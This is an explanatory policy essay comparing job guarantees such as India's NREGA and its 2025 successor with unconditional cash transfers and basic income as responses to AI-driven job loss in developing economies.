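# Job Guarantees and Cash Transfers as Responses to AI Job Loss in Developing Economies

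## What a job guarantee and a cash transfer are

When a worker loses a job to artificial intelligence (AI), a government can offer the worker another job or money. Rich countries usually begin with unemployment insurance, which pays people who contributed while they had jobs. Few people in poorer countries have it. The share of unemployed people who receive any cash benefit is 5.5 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.8 per cent in low-income ones, according to *The employment guarantee as a tool in the fight against poverty*, by the United Nations expert on extreme poverty (De Schutter, 2023). Most workers in these countries are not on a payroll from which contributions could be deducted. Informal work makes up 83.4 per cent of employment in lower-middle-income countries and 90.2 per cent in low-income ones, according to International Labour Organization (ILO) figures reported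 by Macao News.

AI can eliminate jobs in a developing economy directly, when a local bank or insurer hands its clerks' tasks to software. It can also do so indirectly, when a foreign company that used to buy bookkeeping or customer support from the country starts doing the work at home with AI. Lennon (2026) reported for UN News that the ILO expected global unemployment to hold steady at about 4.9 per cent in 2026, but warned that AI and uncertain trade policy could weaken an already poor job market for the young.

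A job guarantee is a standing public promise to employ anyone in a defined group who asks for work, at a fixed wage. An unconditional cash transfer is money given with no requirement to work, train or spend it in a particular way. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular unconditional transfer to every individual in a community or country. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner stress in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that neither a UBI nor a job guarantee depends on past contributions, a work history or proof that the applicant has used up all savings. In principle, a street vendor so qualifies on the same terms as a bank clerk, which is much of the appeal in places where insurance covers few people.

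### Guaranteed work and ordinary public works

Governments have long paid poor people to dig ponds and build roads in bad years. *The Politics and Bureaucratics of Rural Public Works* (Moore and Jadhav, 2006) traces some of the Indian procedures back to colonial famine codes. Public works are paid work on public projects, provided as income support, whether or not everyone who asks is entitled to it. Most such programmes offer no such entitlement. A ministry spends a fixed budget on projects and stops hiring when the money runs out. If the budget is B and a day's employment costs c, the programme supplies B/c days, however many people want them.

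Under a job guarantee, the demand for work determines the budget. If people ask for D days of work and each day costs c, the government has to pay c × D. In a drought or a wave of layoffs, D rises and so does the total cost.

India's legislators gave as one reason for passing the National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005, or NREGA, that the existing programme did not assure people of work on demand. The statement of objects in India Code's *The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act, 2005* (2005), the official text of the law, describes that programme as "allocation-based". In 2002-03 and 2003-04, it supplied an average of barely 20 days of work a year to each rural household below the poverty line.

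According to De Schutter, human rights treaties already oblige states to do what they can to create jobs, but a job guarantee goes further by making the state the employer of last resort and giving jobseekers an enforceable right to a job. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme covered about a tenth of the population in 2018, but it is not a guarantee in this sense. It operates in drought-prone areas, community meetings help select the households, and people who are not selected have no claim to a place.

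### NREGA from registration to payday

NREGA promised every rural household 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. On 1 July 2026 a new law, the 2025 Act or VB-G RAM G, replaced it and raised the promise to 125 days (The Pioneer, *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force*, 2026). The steps below follow the text of the older law, as amended to 2017, because nearly all the Indian evidence comes from it.

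To register a household, an adult willing to do manual work gave the family's names, ages and address to the gram panchayat, the elected village council, which had 15 days to issue a job card. The card carried photographs of the registered adults and a bank or post office account number for their wages, and was valid for at least five years. To get work, an adult on the card had to apply separately, in writing, in person or by telephone, normally for at least 14 days of continuous employment. The official who took the application had to register it and issue a dated receipt. Without the receipt, an applicant would have had trouble proving that a deadline had passed.

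The local authorities then had 15 days to supply work. According to the text on India Code, the site had to be within five kilometres of the applicant's village where possible. If it was farther away, the wage rose by a tenth to cover travel and living costs. At least a third of the beneficiaries had to be women. Designing a project only after people asked for work would have taken too long, so the law required each council to keep a "shelf" of possible projects, such as irrigation channels, tree planting or village roads. A new site could normally open once ten labourers were available.

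Wages were due weekly, and no later than two weeks after the work was done. After that, workers could claim compensation of 0.05 per cent of the unpaid wages for each day of delay. This was a weak deterrent, since it came to only Rs 1.50 a day on Rs 3,000 of late wages.

If applicants got no work within the 15 days, the state government owed them an unemployment allowance of at least a quarter of the wage for the first 30 days in a financial year and at least half after that. The allowance ended when the council called the applicant to a site, or when the household had received either 100 days of work or a total in wages and allowance equal to 100 days' wages. The central government paid the whole unskilled wage bill and up to three-quarters of the cost of materials, so providing work took fairly little of a state's own money. The state had to pay the entire allowance itself, which gave it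 a financial reason to find people work.

In practice, as Ravallion (2018) points out in *Guaranteed Employment or Guaranteed Income?*, the same arrangement gave states a reason not to record requests they could not meet. Official records for 2009-10 show that 99.4 per cent of the households that demanded work received it. Ravallion finds this unbelievable, since household surveys for the same year show extensive rationing, in which people who want guaranteed work and are entitled to it are turned away. The law also gave states some leeway over the allowance by making it subject to their "economic capacity".

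The 100 days were for each household, so three displaced workers living together had to share them. The law also did not cover towns.

### The Maharashtra scheme

NREGA was modelled on the Employment Guarantee Scheme of Maharashtra, a western Indian state. The scheme developed in stages, though Ravallion dates it to 1973. V. S. Page, a Congress politician with socialist leanings, started an experiment in one village in 1965. By Moore and Jadhav's account, a statewide scheme followed in 1972, just as a severe drought set in, and the government suspended it from late 1972 to early 1974 in favour of central relief works. In September 1974 the state assembly passed a resolution creating the scheme, and in 1977 it passed an Act, which took effect in January 1979.

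Jadhav's *Elite Politics and Maharashtra's Employment Guarantee Scheme* recounts that the chief minister pledged Rs 5 crore (50 million rupees) in March 1973, which proved too little. The government told the legislature in 1974 that a lack of plan funds would never be an excuse. By 1975 the state had introduced special taxes on professions, industry, property and other sources thought able to pay. The proceeds went into a separate fund, which the state matched from its ordinary revenue, and officials released money from it according to the need for work. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Maharashtra had set aside a source of money for c × D, whereas most public works had only B.

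To claim the right, at least 50 people in a locality had to ask for work together. The state then had to provide it within eight kilometres of their homes or pay an allowance. Officials kept enough project designs ready to meet at least one and a half times the expected demand. According to Jadhav, the state deliberately set the wage below farm wages and offered work only in the slack season, which protected landowners' supply of cheap labour. From 1975-76 to 1987-88, the scheme provided an average of about ten days of work a year per member of the rural labour force.

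NREGA's drafters acknowledged that they drew on Maharashtra's earlier job guarantee. Both schemes have a shelf of projects prepared in advance, a limit on how far away the work can be, and an unemployment allowance. *The Maharashtra Employment Guarantee Act, 1977*, as published on India Code, still contained chapters on guaranteed rural work and the unemployment allowance in April 2026.

### Design choices for cash

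A cash transfer needs no worksites or supervisors. Designing one mostly means deciding who receives the money, in what portions and for how long.

The most disputed choice is between universal and targeted payments. Ravallion explains that, at one extreme, a government could top up each poor household to exactly the poverty line. This would cost little on paper, but officials would need to know everyone's income, and poor people would have no reason to earn more, because they would lose a rupee of transfer for each extra rupee they earned. Officials often use a proxy means test instead, a formula that estimates income from observable things such as household size, location and possessions, and pay those who score below a cut-off. Some poor families miss out (exclusion errors) and some better-off families get paid (inclusion errors). A UBI avoids exclusion errors by design but leads to many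 inclusion errors, although a progressive income tax can recover the money from people with high incomes.

In *Which is better*, Chowns (2018) favours a middle course of paying everyone in a category that is easy to check, such as children or people over 60. "Workers who lost their jobs to AI" would be hard to check, because an informal worker may be unable to document the job, let alone why it ended.

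Payments can go to individuals or to households. Under UBI proposals, they go to individuals, which can strengthen a woman's position in a family where the husband controls the income. Ravallion notes that this can have the opposite effect where existing transfers already go to women.

A cash transfer can pay the same yearly sum monthly or all at once. Monthly payments resemble a wage and cover food and rent. A lump sum can pay for livestock, tools or a shop's first stock, which a poor household may be unable to save or borrow for. Someone who has just lost a salary might prefer monthly payments if there is another job to wait for, and a lump sum if there isn't.

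Lastly, a transfer can be temporary or permanent. Alaska pays all its residents a dividend from a permanent fund built on oil and mineral revenue. A German trial that Kasy and Lehner helped evaluate paid 1,200 euros a month for three years. People who know the payments will stop have good reason to keep their jobs, so their behaviour is a weak guide to what they would do with an income for life.

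### Pilots and national entitlements

A cash pilot differs from a national entitlement in its financing, scale and legal status, as well as its duration. A charity or research grant usually brings outside money into a pilot area, whereas a government has to raise taxes or cut other spending to fund a national scheme, and some of those who lose by this may be poor. Ravallion cites simulations for European countries in which replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income left some poor people worse off and could raise the poverty rate. Payments to everyone in a district might also change wages or prices, which payments to a few hundred families will hardly affect. When a pilot ends, its recipients have no right to demand that it continue.

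Ravallion wrote in 2018 that no country had tried a full UBI at national level. Job guarantees have also been piloted, including in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, where Kasy and Lehner evaluated the scheme, but India ran one throughout its countryside for most of two decades, with late wages and corruption. Comparisons therefore tend to set a long-running public programme with known problems against a carefully run cash trial, which probably makes cash look better than it is.

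### Who turns up, and what they give up

Public works tend to attract only people with no better option, because the work is hard and the pay is low. Economists call this self-targeting. The drawback is forgone earnings, the money participants would have earned in the time they spend on the project.

Because participants give up other earnings, a job guarantee can attract poorer workers and deter better-paid ones without officials checking their incomes. The average notified wage under the 2025 Act is about Rs 327 a day, according to Prokerala's *VB-G RAM G Act kicks in nationwide with 10 pc hike* (2026), so ten days at a worksite pay Rs 3,270. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a farm labourer can find casual work on four of those ten days, at Rs 300 a day. She gives up Rs 1,200 by going to the worksite and gains Rs 2,070 overall. A clerk who earns Rs 600 a day stays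 away because she would give up Rs 6,000.

Suppose the government closes the site and divides the Rs 3,270 equally between the two women. The labourer receives Rs 1,635, less than she gained from the work, because half the money went to the clerk. But a worksite also needs supervisors and materials. If these cost Rs 900, the whole budget is Rs 4,170, and an equal split gives each woman Rs 2,085, slightly more than the labourer gained from the work. She also keeps her six free days. If the village had more clerks and fewer labourers, a labourer would again gain more from the work than from cash.

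Ravallion cites a study of Bihar, one of India's poorest states, in which NREGA workers gave up other work equal to 40 to 45 per cent of the days they spent on the scheme. Participation there ranged from 35 per cent among the poorest to almost nothing among the richest, according to research quoted by De Schutter, who attributes this largely to the low wage. A government that raises the wage to a decent level will draw in people who are less poor, and must then find more money or turn some applicants away.

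If the clerk loses her job to AI, she no longer gives up any earnings by going to the worksite, so she gains Rs 3,270. Self-targeting depends on what people could earn now, not on what they used to earn. It is harder to say whether she would take up digging for little more than half her old pay.

Kasy and Lehner would judge either policy by its effect on recipients' welfare, especially their freedom to choose; by its effect on the labour market through workers' outside option, the best alternative they have if they leave or refuse a job; and by its cost to the public budget. In developing economies, the dispute is also about which displaced workers each policy would reach, whether paid work gives people something that money cannot, and how much work each policy would create for an overstretched local administration. Supporters of the two policies also disagree about which is more likely to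 survive a change of government, and about what a promise of work would mean if demand for human labour fell permanently.

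## The case for guaranteeing work

For years, Silicon Valley's best-known answer to the prospect of mass job loss was a universal basic income (UBI). Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton, objects that its promoters offered it as a way to cope with permanently higher joblessness, which he thinks governments should try to prevent. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, proposes full employment as the goal. He makes the same criticism of newer plans for an "AI dividend" and for universal basic capital, under which everyone would own an equal stake in AI companies.

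Sperling agrees with supporters of these plans that if AI makes a few people enormously rich, governments should find a way to share the gains, but he disagrees with them about how to spend the revenue. He argues that dividing it equally would crowd out spending on new jobs, and that supporters of doing so undervalue work, neglect how full employment helps raise wages, and overlook needs that extra workers could meet.

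Sperling concludes that the public would not accept payments as a substitute for meaningful work. He cites a poll, taken when unemployment was only 4.1 per cent, in which 70 per cent of Americans feared that AI would reduce job opportunities. The poll is weak support, since people who fear for their jobs may be thinking mainly of the pay. Sperling also points to the poor health, divorces and early deaths that follow long unemployment. But people who lose a job also lose its income, and only a comparison of paid work with the same amount of cash could separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

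The argument about wages is that when few people are out of work, employers have to compete for staff, and workers can claim a larger share of what they produce. Sperling thinks this matters especially in the AI era, presumably because a company that can threaten to automate a job has less reason to pay more for it. A UBI might help someone hold out for a better offer, but it would not add another employer to compete for them.

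Sperling put figures on the crowding-out argument in a January 2026 essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. The UBI that Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, proposed for the United States would cost over $3 trillion a year. Half of that could pay for 20 million jobs at $75,000 each. By Sperling's estimate, the government could also fund child allowances, wage bonuses and retraining, and still spend about $1 trillion less than on a UBI. The $3 trillion is a gross figure, and taxes could recover part of it.

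Sperling counts only about 1.5 million skilled support workers for the 8 to 16 million Americans with conditions such as autism or cerebral palsy. He also counts 8 million pupils in schools without a counsellor. He calls the jobs that would meet these needs "double dignity jobs" because they would give one person a decent living and another person help. On this view, a fall in demand for office workers would free people to do work that society already needs but does not pay for.

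Sperling's main precedent is the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Unemployment was 24.9 per cent in 1933. Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques could cost much less than public jobs, which required the government to house, transport, feed and supervise people. Roosevelt still chose jobs, saying that relief had to protect people's "self-reliance and courage and determination" as well as keep them from destitution. He also believed that taxpayers would be more willing to support people who were contributing.

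In this history, work is the more expensive option, so the case for it depends on how much one values what work adds. Sperling's own plan would create jobs by funding services, for instance by guaranteeing home care to those who need it. It is not strictly a job guarantee, because a laid-off clerk could apply for one of the new jobs but would not be entitled to one.

### Public hiring as a stabiliser and a wage floor

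Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at the Levy Economics Institute, has worked for about thirty years on a version of the job guarantee in which anyone could demand work. It builds on the economist Hyman Minsky's proposal that government act as employer of last resort. Tcherneva and her colleagues call the public workforce a buffer stock, like the grain that some governments buy when prices are low and sell when they are high.

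The government offers a job at a fixed base wage to anyone who wants one. When private companies lay people off, some of them take these jobs, so public employment rises without a new decision by parliament. These workers go on buying food and paying rent, which protects the businesses they buy from and limits further layoffs. When the economy recovers, companies hire people back by offering more than the base wage. The public workforce then shrinks, and the government spends less.

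Suppose 50 people in an Indian village lose jobs that paid Rs 500 a day. Without any support, the village loses Rs 25,000 of daily income. If all 50 move to public jobs at Rs 327, roughly the average wage under the 2025 Act, the loss falls to Rs 8,650. A fixed UBI would support spending in good years and bad, but payments would not rise when layoffs came.

The base wage also acts as a floor for private pay. Someone with a guaranteed job on offer has little reason to accept less elsewhere, so employers have to match it. A legal minimum wage has the same aim, but inspectors must enforce it, which is hard when most employers are informal. It also does nothing for people without a job. Rationing guaranteed jobs weakens the wage floor, because a labourer whom the council turns away has no better alternative than before.

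Many economists worry that full employment would push up prices. In the standard view, some unemployment restrains wage demands, and policymakers should keep unemployment above the rate at which inflation starts to accelerate. Tcherneva (2026), in *After the Wreckage*, argues that a pool of public workers controls inflation better and more humanely than a pool of unemployed ones. De Schutter expects at most a modest, one-off rise in prices as labour costs rise, and notes that public employment schemes in poorer countries have not raised inflation. But most of those schemes were small or paid little, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of a generous guarantee.

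India's experience in 2020 offers some support for the stabiliser theory. After the pandemic struck, days worked under NREGA rose by 94 per cent on the previous year. De Schutter cites a survey in parts of four states which found that, among households that had lost other income, extra earnings from the scheme replaced 20 to 80 per cent of the loss. The survey also found unmet demand for work and late payments.

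But the pandemic was temporary, and the theory relies on a recovery. If AI took over bookkeeping for good, companies would not hire the bookkeepers back, and the public workforce would stay large or keep growing. Tcherneva has herself moved towards supporting a permanent programme, although the reasons she gives are insecure employment and the decline of American public services. She writes that the stabiliser framing "was useful but is no longer sufficient", and that employers cut costs in good times as well as bad by imposing irregular hours, withholding wages and misclassifying employees as contractors.

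Tcherneva now wants the guarantee to set a standard for hours, benefits and conditions as well as pay. An Uber driver, for example, could leave for a public job with regular hours, such as running a meal service or staffing a health clinic, and Uber would have to improve its terms to keep its drivers. She has also given up her earlier view that a job guarantee should be as small as possible.

A permanent workforce suits lasting displacement better than a temporary one, but it loses some of the appeal of the original scheme, whose costs fell automatically in a boom. The two purposes also conflict in practice. A ditch-clearing project can let its workers go when private hiring picks up, but a nursery cannot, and training nursery staff makes little sense if they will leave in six months. De Schutter acknowledges this tension and would let local communities decide which purpose matters more.

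### The argument for poorer countries

De Schutter argues that jobs are scarce even though there is plenty of work to be done. He expects an additional 470 million people in developing countries to be looking for work between 2019 and 2035. Economic growth may not employ them, because automation can raise output while reducing employment, and growth based on oil or minerals needs few workers. ILO simulations for 45 countries with 60 per cent of the world's population suggest that meeting international goals for health, education and care would take 117 million more jobs than current trends will produce.

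De Schutter argues that markets leave this work undone because much of it benefits everyone or serves people who cannot pay. A job guarantee would put the unemployed to work on it. But governments also leave it undone because they lack revenue. De Schutter thinks general taxation would be justified, and mentions other sources of funds, such as foreign aid in Ethiopia and oil revenue in Trinidad and Tobago. These examples show that some governments have found money for public employment, but not that a poor country could afford to employ everyone who asked for a job.

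De Schutter also expects a job guarantee to be especially helpful where most work is informal. A street trader or casual labourer with guaranteed work to fall back on could refuse the worst employers. Women, who often have few other paid options in rural areas, made up 58 per cent of NREGA's beneficiaries in 2022-23.

Public projects can also help people who never work on them. An Indonesian programme built irrigation channels that extended the growing season and raised rice output by 50 per cent. Irrigation under Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme raised vegetable yields by 12 per cent. Cash recipients also invest, but usually in their own farms and shops, and a family can rarely build a canal on its own.

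### Work as a right in India

In India, the case for NREGA depended less on economics and more on legal rights. Under Article 41 of the constitution, the state should secure the right to work within the limits of its economic capacity, but no court can enforce that article directly. Jean Drèze, a Belgian-born Indian economist who helped to draft NREGA, argued that an Act would let labourers demand work as something the state owes them, and organise to get it. Under an ordinary scheme, he argued, they would depend on the goodwill of officials, and a ministry could cut the budget at any time.

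Drèze and other campaigners also expected guaranteed work to change relations in the village. A labourer who could get work from the council would have less need to accept a landowner's terms. A woman with her own wages would depend less on her husband, and fewer families would have to migrate for work in the dry months.

Sperling argues for guaranteeing work largely because of what work does for the person doing it. Someone who regards work as a right could accept that cash makes people just as happy and still believe that the state owes them a job. No experiment can settle whether the state owes people jobs. The other claims can be tested: that work improves lives in ways that cash does not, that a guarantee raises private wages, that governments can run useful projects at a bearable cost, and that a legal right gives labourers power over officials. Some officials never record requests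 for work, and so never have to pay an allowance, which is evidence against the last claim.

### Pressley's resolution

In the United States, Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed an enforceable right to a job for every adult who wants one. She first introduced her resolution in 2021 and reintroduced it on 17 September 2026, as her office announced in *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). The federal government would fund the jobs, and local communities would help run them. Like Tcherneva, Pressley expects the guarantee to steady the economy in recessions and force low-wage employers to improve their offers.

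The announcement from Ayanna Pressley's office focused on rising unemployment and on discrimination, especially against Black workers. In a social media post shown on her Votewiser profile page, *Ayanna Pressley MA Democratic Representative*, she also presented the job guarantee as a response to AI displacement. The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

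Pressley set out the design in more detail in an earlier version, *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government to create a Federal job guarantee* (2024). Workers would receive health insurance, paid leave and retirement benefits. They could care for children and old people, assist in schools and libraries, repair housing, or produce scientific and artistic work for public use. The programme would not replace unemployment insurance or displace existing public employees. The resolution only expressed the House's opinion, so passing it would not have created any jobs.

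The pay makes this policy very different from India's. At any recent exchange rate, $25 is more than five days' wages under the 2025 Act. India relies on a low wage to deter people who have better options. Pressley's wage would attract people who already have jobs. According to the 2024 text, 24 per cent of full-time American workers earned less than $15 an hour, and all of them would gain by moving. A developing country that set its guaranteed wage as high relative to private pay would have to find work for a large part of its existing workforce as well as for the unemployed.

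### Make-work, scale and displaced office staff

Critics have long predicted that a government obliged to employ everyone would invent pointless tasks. Sperling replies that the New Deal produced national parks and travelling libraries for rural readers. De Schutter proposes letting residents choose the projects, as a French scheme for the long-term unemployed does.

Tcherneva denies that make-work or shirking explains the failings of past programmes. In almost every case, she writes, governments underfunded them and designed them to be temporary. She may well be right, but her theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any bad result on a lack of political will. It matters little to a jobless person whether a project failed because the idea was bad or because the government spent too little on it. NREGA is a fairer test than most because it had a permanent legal basis,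 though its supporters would say that it was also underfunded.

After a sudden wave of layoffs, a job guarantee would also have to create millions of jobs quickly. Pressley's 2024 text cites New Deal programmes that created over six million jobs in less than a year. India's NREGA was larger still, with 76 million beneficiary households in 2020-21, according to De Schutter. These programmes relied heavily on manual labour, which governments can organise with a few supervisors and simple tools. Care and teaching jobs need more training and closer oversight, and mistakes in them can hurt people.

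Some American Democrats want the AI industry to pay for the expansion. Representative Greg Casar called for a mass employment programme of this kind in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that models process, and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care. A country that buys its AI from abroad could tax AI use, but would find it much harder to tax the developers' profits.

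The objection most relevant to AI is that the jobs offered may not suit the people AI displaces. Sperling accepts that it is unrealistic to expect every programmer to become a care worker. He argues that new care jobs would strengthen the labour market as a whole, and that some displaced workers or their spouses would take them. The rest would need separate help to find another career.

He also cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues on American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Employment there eventually recovered through health, education and other services, but the new jobs went more to people entering the labour market than to the former factory workers. A job guarantee could likewise restore a country's employment rate while doing little for clerks who had lost their jobs, unless it offered work they were willing to take.

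Tcherneva thinks a job guarantee could match people's existing skills to public needs, including the skills of workers whom private employers reject as overqualified. De Schutter suggests paying more for education and experience, which would make the scheme more attractive to the insecure middle class but also more expensive, and would weaken self-targeting.

NREGA's unskilled manual work was a poor match for workers such as former bank clerks, but public employment in developing countries can take other forms. Between October 2020 and December 2022, South Africa's Presidential Employment Stimulus created 795,151 jobs, about three-quarters of them for teaching assistants and other school support staff. A former bank clerk could do many of these jobs, although nobody had a legal right to one.

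## The case for guaranteeing income

A bank clerk who loses her job to AI might make a good teaching assistant, but she might prefer to retrain, open a shop or look after a sick parent. Supporters of unconditional cash think she can judge this better than a ministry can, and that a government willing to spend money on her should give it to her without requiring work in return.

### What a work condition takes away

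Economists usually define welfare as utility, a measure of how highly people rank the things they could do or have, and assume that people choose the available option they rank highest. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner point out that, by this definition, attaching a work requirement to a benefit can never make the recipient better off.

Suppose a government offers a labourer Rs 327 a day to dig an irrigation channel. She can dig and take the money, or refuse and get nothing. Now suppose it pays her the Rs 327 whether or not she digs, and keeps the site open to anyone who wants to dig. She can still dig and have the Rs 327, but she can also spend the day on her own field or earn another Rs 300 from a neighbour. She has gained options and lost none, so her best option must be at least as good as before.

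The example depends on the site staying open. If a government closes it and pays cash instead, people lose the option of a job. The argument therefore counts against making people work for a benefit, but it cannot show that cash is better than an offer of work.

Supporters of guaranteed work could also reject the assumptions behind the argument for cash. Someone who has been unemployed for months may not foresee how much a routine and colleagues would help. The argument also leaves out benefits to other people, such as farmers whose fields are watered by an irrigation channel that participants dig. And it depends on each person receiving the same payment under either program, whereas a work requirement discourages people with better options from enrolling, which leaves more money for those who do.

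Many supporters of cash value freedom of choice for its own sake, even when people choose badly. Some evidence suggests that recipients value it too. In the German trial that paid 1,200 euros a month, recipients' mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose improved a great deal, which Kasy and Lehner link to a stronger feeling of control over their lives. Several trials in the United States and Canada found weaker or no effects on mental health. Kasy and Lehner suspect that payments have to be generous and predictable before people can change much about how they live.

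### Whether it matters if people work less

A common objection to guaranteed income is that people who receive it will work less. Kasy and Lehner answer this with the envelope theorem, a standard result about people who are already making their best choice.

A tailor who sets her own hours and earns Rs 50 an hour sews until the pay for a little more work is worth about as much to her as the free time she would lose. If she receives an extra Rs 20 a day and sews slightly less, the time she gains is worth about as much to her as the pay she gives up, so she is better off by about Rs 20 a day whether or not she changes her hours.

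In symbols, let u(c, h) be her utility from consumption c and hours of work h. With an hourly wage w and a transfer T, she consumes wh + T. If V(T) is the highest utility she can reach, then

dV/dT = u_c + (w·u_c + u_h) × dh/dT

Here u_c is the value to her of an extra rupee, and u_h, which is negative, is the effect on her of an extra hour's work. The bracket equals zero at the hours she chose, because otherwise she would have chosen differently, and so only u_c remains.

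When people who receive a guaranteed income work fewer hours, the government loses some of the tax on their earnings. In a German trial, the payments had essentially no effect on whether people had jobs, but some recipients moved to part-time work. Public revenue fell by about 90 euros a month per recipient, or 7.5 per cent of the transfer. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), written for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international charity, describes a US trial that gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. In a country where most workers are informal and pay no income tax, the lost revenue would probably be smaller.

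The theorem strictly applies only to small changes, and a full basic income would be a large one. It also assumes that people choose their hours, which fits the tailor better than the clerk. If nobody will hire the clerk, an extra hour of paid work would be worth more to her than the free time it took up, so a job offer would make her better off directly. A supporter of guaranteed work can therefore accept the mathematics and still argue that the assumption fails for people who have lost their jobs to AI.

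### Cash and bargaining power

Kasy and Lehner argue that unconditional cash improves every worker's outside option, while benefits tied to employment weaken it, because a worker who quits loses the benefit along with the wage.

In a hypothetical example, a worker adds Rs 500 a day to an employer's income and could make Rs 100 a day on her own. Together they gain Rs 400, and if they split this equally, she earns Rs 300, which is Rs 100 plus half the gain.

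The government now pays Rs 60 a day to people with jobs. The joint gain rises to Rs 460, and an equal split gives the worker Rs 330 in total, including the Rs 60 from the government. Her employer therefore pays her Rs 270 instead of Rs 300 and gains half of the subsidy. If the government instead pays the Rs 60 to everyone, employed or not, she cannot lose it by leaving her job, so her wage stays at Rs 300 and she keeps the whole Rs 60.

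The objection that a basic income would subsidise low wages applies much more to benefits such as the US Earned Income Tax Credit, which only people with earnings can claim, than to unconditional cash. In a competitive labour market, unconditional cash would lower wages only if it increased the number of people looking for work, and it seems more likely to reduce that number.

In this simple version, though, cash protects the wage without raising it, because the worker receives the money whether she stays or leaves. Kasy and Lehner have in mind a UBI funded by progressive taxes, which would take back part of the money from people with earnings, so the UBI would be worth more to someone who had quit. Savings would also let a worker wait longer for a decent offer. A guaranteed job at Rs 327 would still put more pressure on this employer, who would have to match that wage or lose the worker.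 Cash can also help outside the workplace, for instance in dealings with an official who can stop a benefit.

Kasy and Lehner accept that a UBI could in theory give employers more power, if people with another income cared less about differences in pay. They found no sign of this in Germany, where the payments hardly changed how large a pay cut people said they would accept before quitting. But the German trial paid only a tiny fraction of the workforce, so it cannot show how employers would respond if all their workers had the money. Kenyan trials that paid whole villages are a better test of this.

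### People who cannot take the job

NREGA offered unskilled manual work, which is no use to someone who has a damaged spine or cannot leave a bedridden parent. A broader job guarantee could offer lighter tasks, but some people would still be too ill, too old or too busy caring for others. In *AI, the Future of Work* (2026), Mureithi argues that a basic income would support care and community work that the labour market leaves unpaid. It would also give people time to retrain.

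Giving cash to everyone can also reduce shame. Claiming a benefit reserved for people who have failed to find work marks them as failures, but receiving a payment that goes to the whole village does not. Kasy and Lehner add that "universal" still has to be defined, and that residency rules might exclude more people than the work-history rules of ordinary insurance. Migrant workers would be the most obvious group to lose out.

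An equal payment to everyone also makes no adjustment for disabled people, who often have higher costs and fewer ways to earn. The economist Reetika Khera has proposed larger payments in India to people who are unlikely to be able to work, instead of small payments to everyone.

### Proposals for India

Members of India's elite discussed a minimum income as early as 1938, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie India. The present debate dates from 2008, when three scholars, including the economist Arvind Subramanian, argued for replacing the central government's anti-poverty schemes with cash. Their reason was that so little of the schemes' money reached poor people. Subramanian later became the government's chief economic adviser, and its annual Economic Survey for 2016-17 included a chapter on basic income.

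Fear of automation was already part of the case for guaranteeing income. Manufacturing's share of Indian employment peaked when income per person was only $700, compared with $14,000 in Sweden, Britain and Italy. Factories may therefore never employ as large a share of Indian workers as they once did of European workers.

The proposals of that period varied widely. The amounts below are in rupees a year, at the prices of the time.

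| Proposal | Recipients | Amount | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranab Bardhan | Everyone | 10,000 | Cuts to subsidies and corporate tax exemptions |
| Vijay Joshi | Everyone | 3,500 | Similar cuts, privatisation and a tax on farm incomes |
| Maitreesh Ghatak | Everyone | 13,432 | Cuts to subsidies for the non-poor, and new taxes |
| Abhijit Banerjee | Every adult | 13,000 | Replacing food rations, NREGA and other schemes |
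| Debraj Ray | Everyone | 10,000–13,000 | A fixed share of GDP |
| Economic Survey | Poorest 75 per cent | 6,540 or 7,620 | Cuts to welfare schemes and middle-class subsidies |
| Reetika Khera | Elderly and disabled people, widows | 12,000 | Expansion of existing pensions |

Bardhan, an economist at Berkeley, far preferred a UBI to the complicated task of identifying the poor. Because India's poverty line was low, paying everyone three-quarters of it seemed affordable, at about 10 per cent of GDP. Most of the money would come from subsidies on things like fuel, fertiliser and electricity, which mainly help better-off Indians. Ghatak wanted payments large enough to lift recipients all the way above the poverty line, partly to strengthen workers' position.

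Khera and Drèze doubted that the savings existed. Bardhan and Joshi had relied on budget figures from 1998-99, and the subsidies had shrunk since then. Drèze supports a basic income in principle but fears the disruption if a government withdraws food rations before it can deliver cash reliably. Khera and Drèze would start with universal pensions and maternity payments, then add more groups over time.

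Ghatak later joined the economist Karthik Muralidharan in proposing a much smaller "inclusive growth dividend", which would give every Indian 1 per cent of GDP per person. The gross cost would therefore be 1 per cent of GDP, which makes it easier to keep NREGA and food rations. The payment would rise as the economy grew. If GDP per person is about Rs 2.5 lakh, each person would receive Rs 2,500 a year, or less than eight days' pay under the 2025 Act. This would be a useful supplement for a poor family of five, but not enough for a laid-off software tester to live on.

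Mihir Shah, a former member of India's Planning Commission, objected to the early cash proposals because rural markets often fail, so cash may not buy what people need. A 2011 trial in Delhi partly addresses this objection. It gave a hundred poor households Rs 1,000 a month in place of subsidised food. They ate no fewer calories, spent more on pulses, fish, eggs and meat, and showed little sign of spending more on alcohol. But Delhi has plenty of shops, so the trial is better evidence on whether poor people waste money than on whether cash would work in remote villages.

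The columnist Swaminathan Aiyar would rather spend the money on better public services. Bardhan could reply that his own plan takes money from fuel subsidies, not schools. But a government able to cut those subsidies could also spend the savings on schools.

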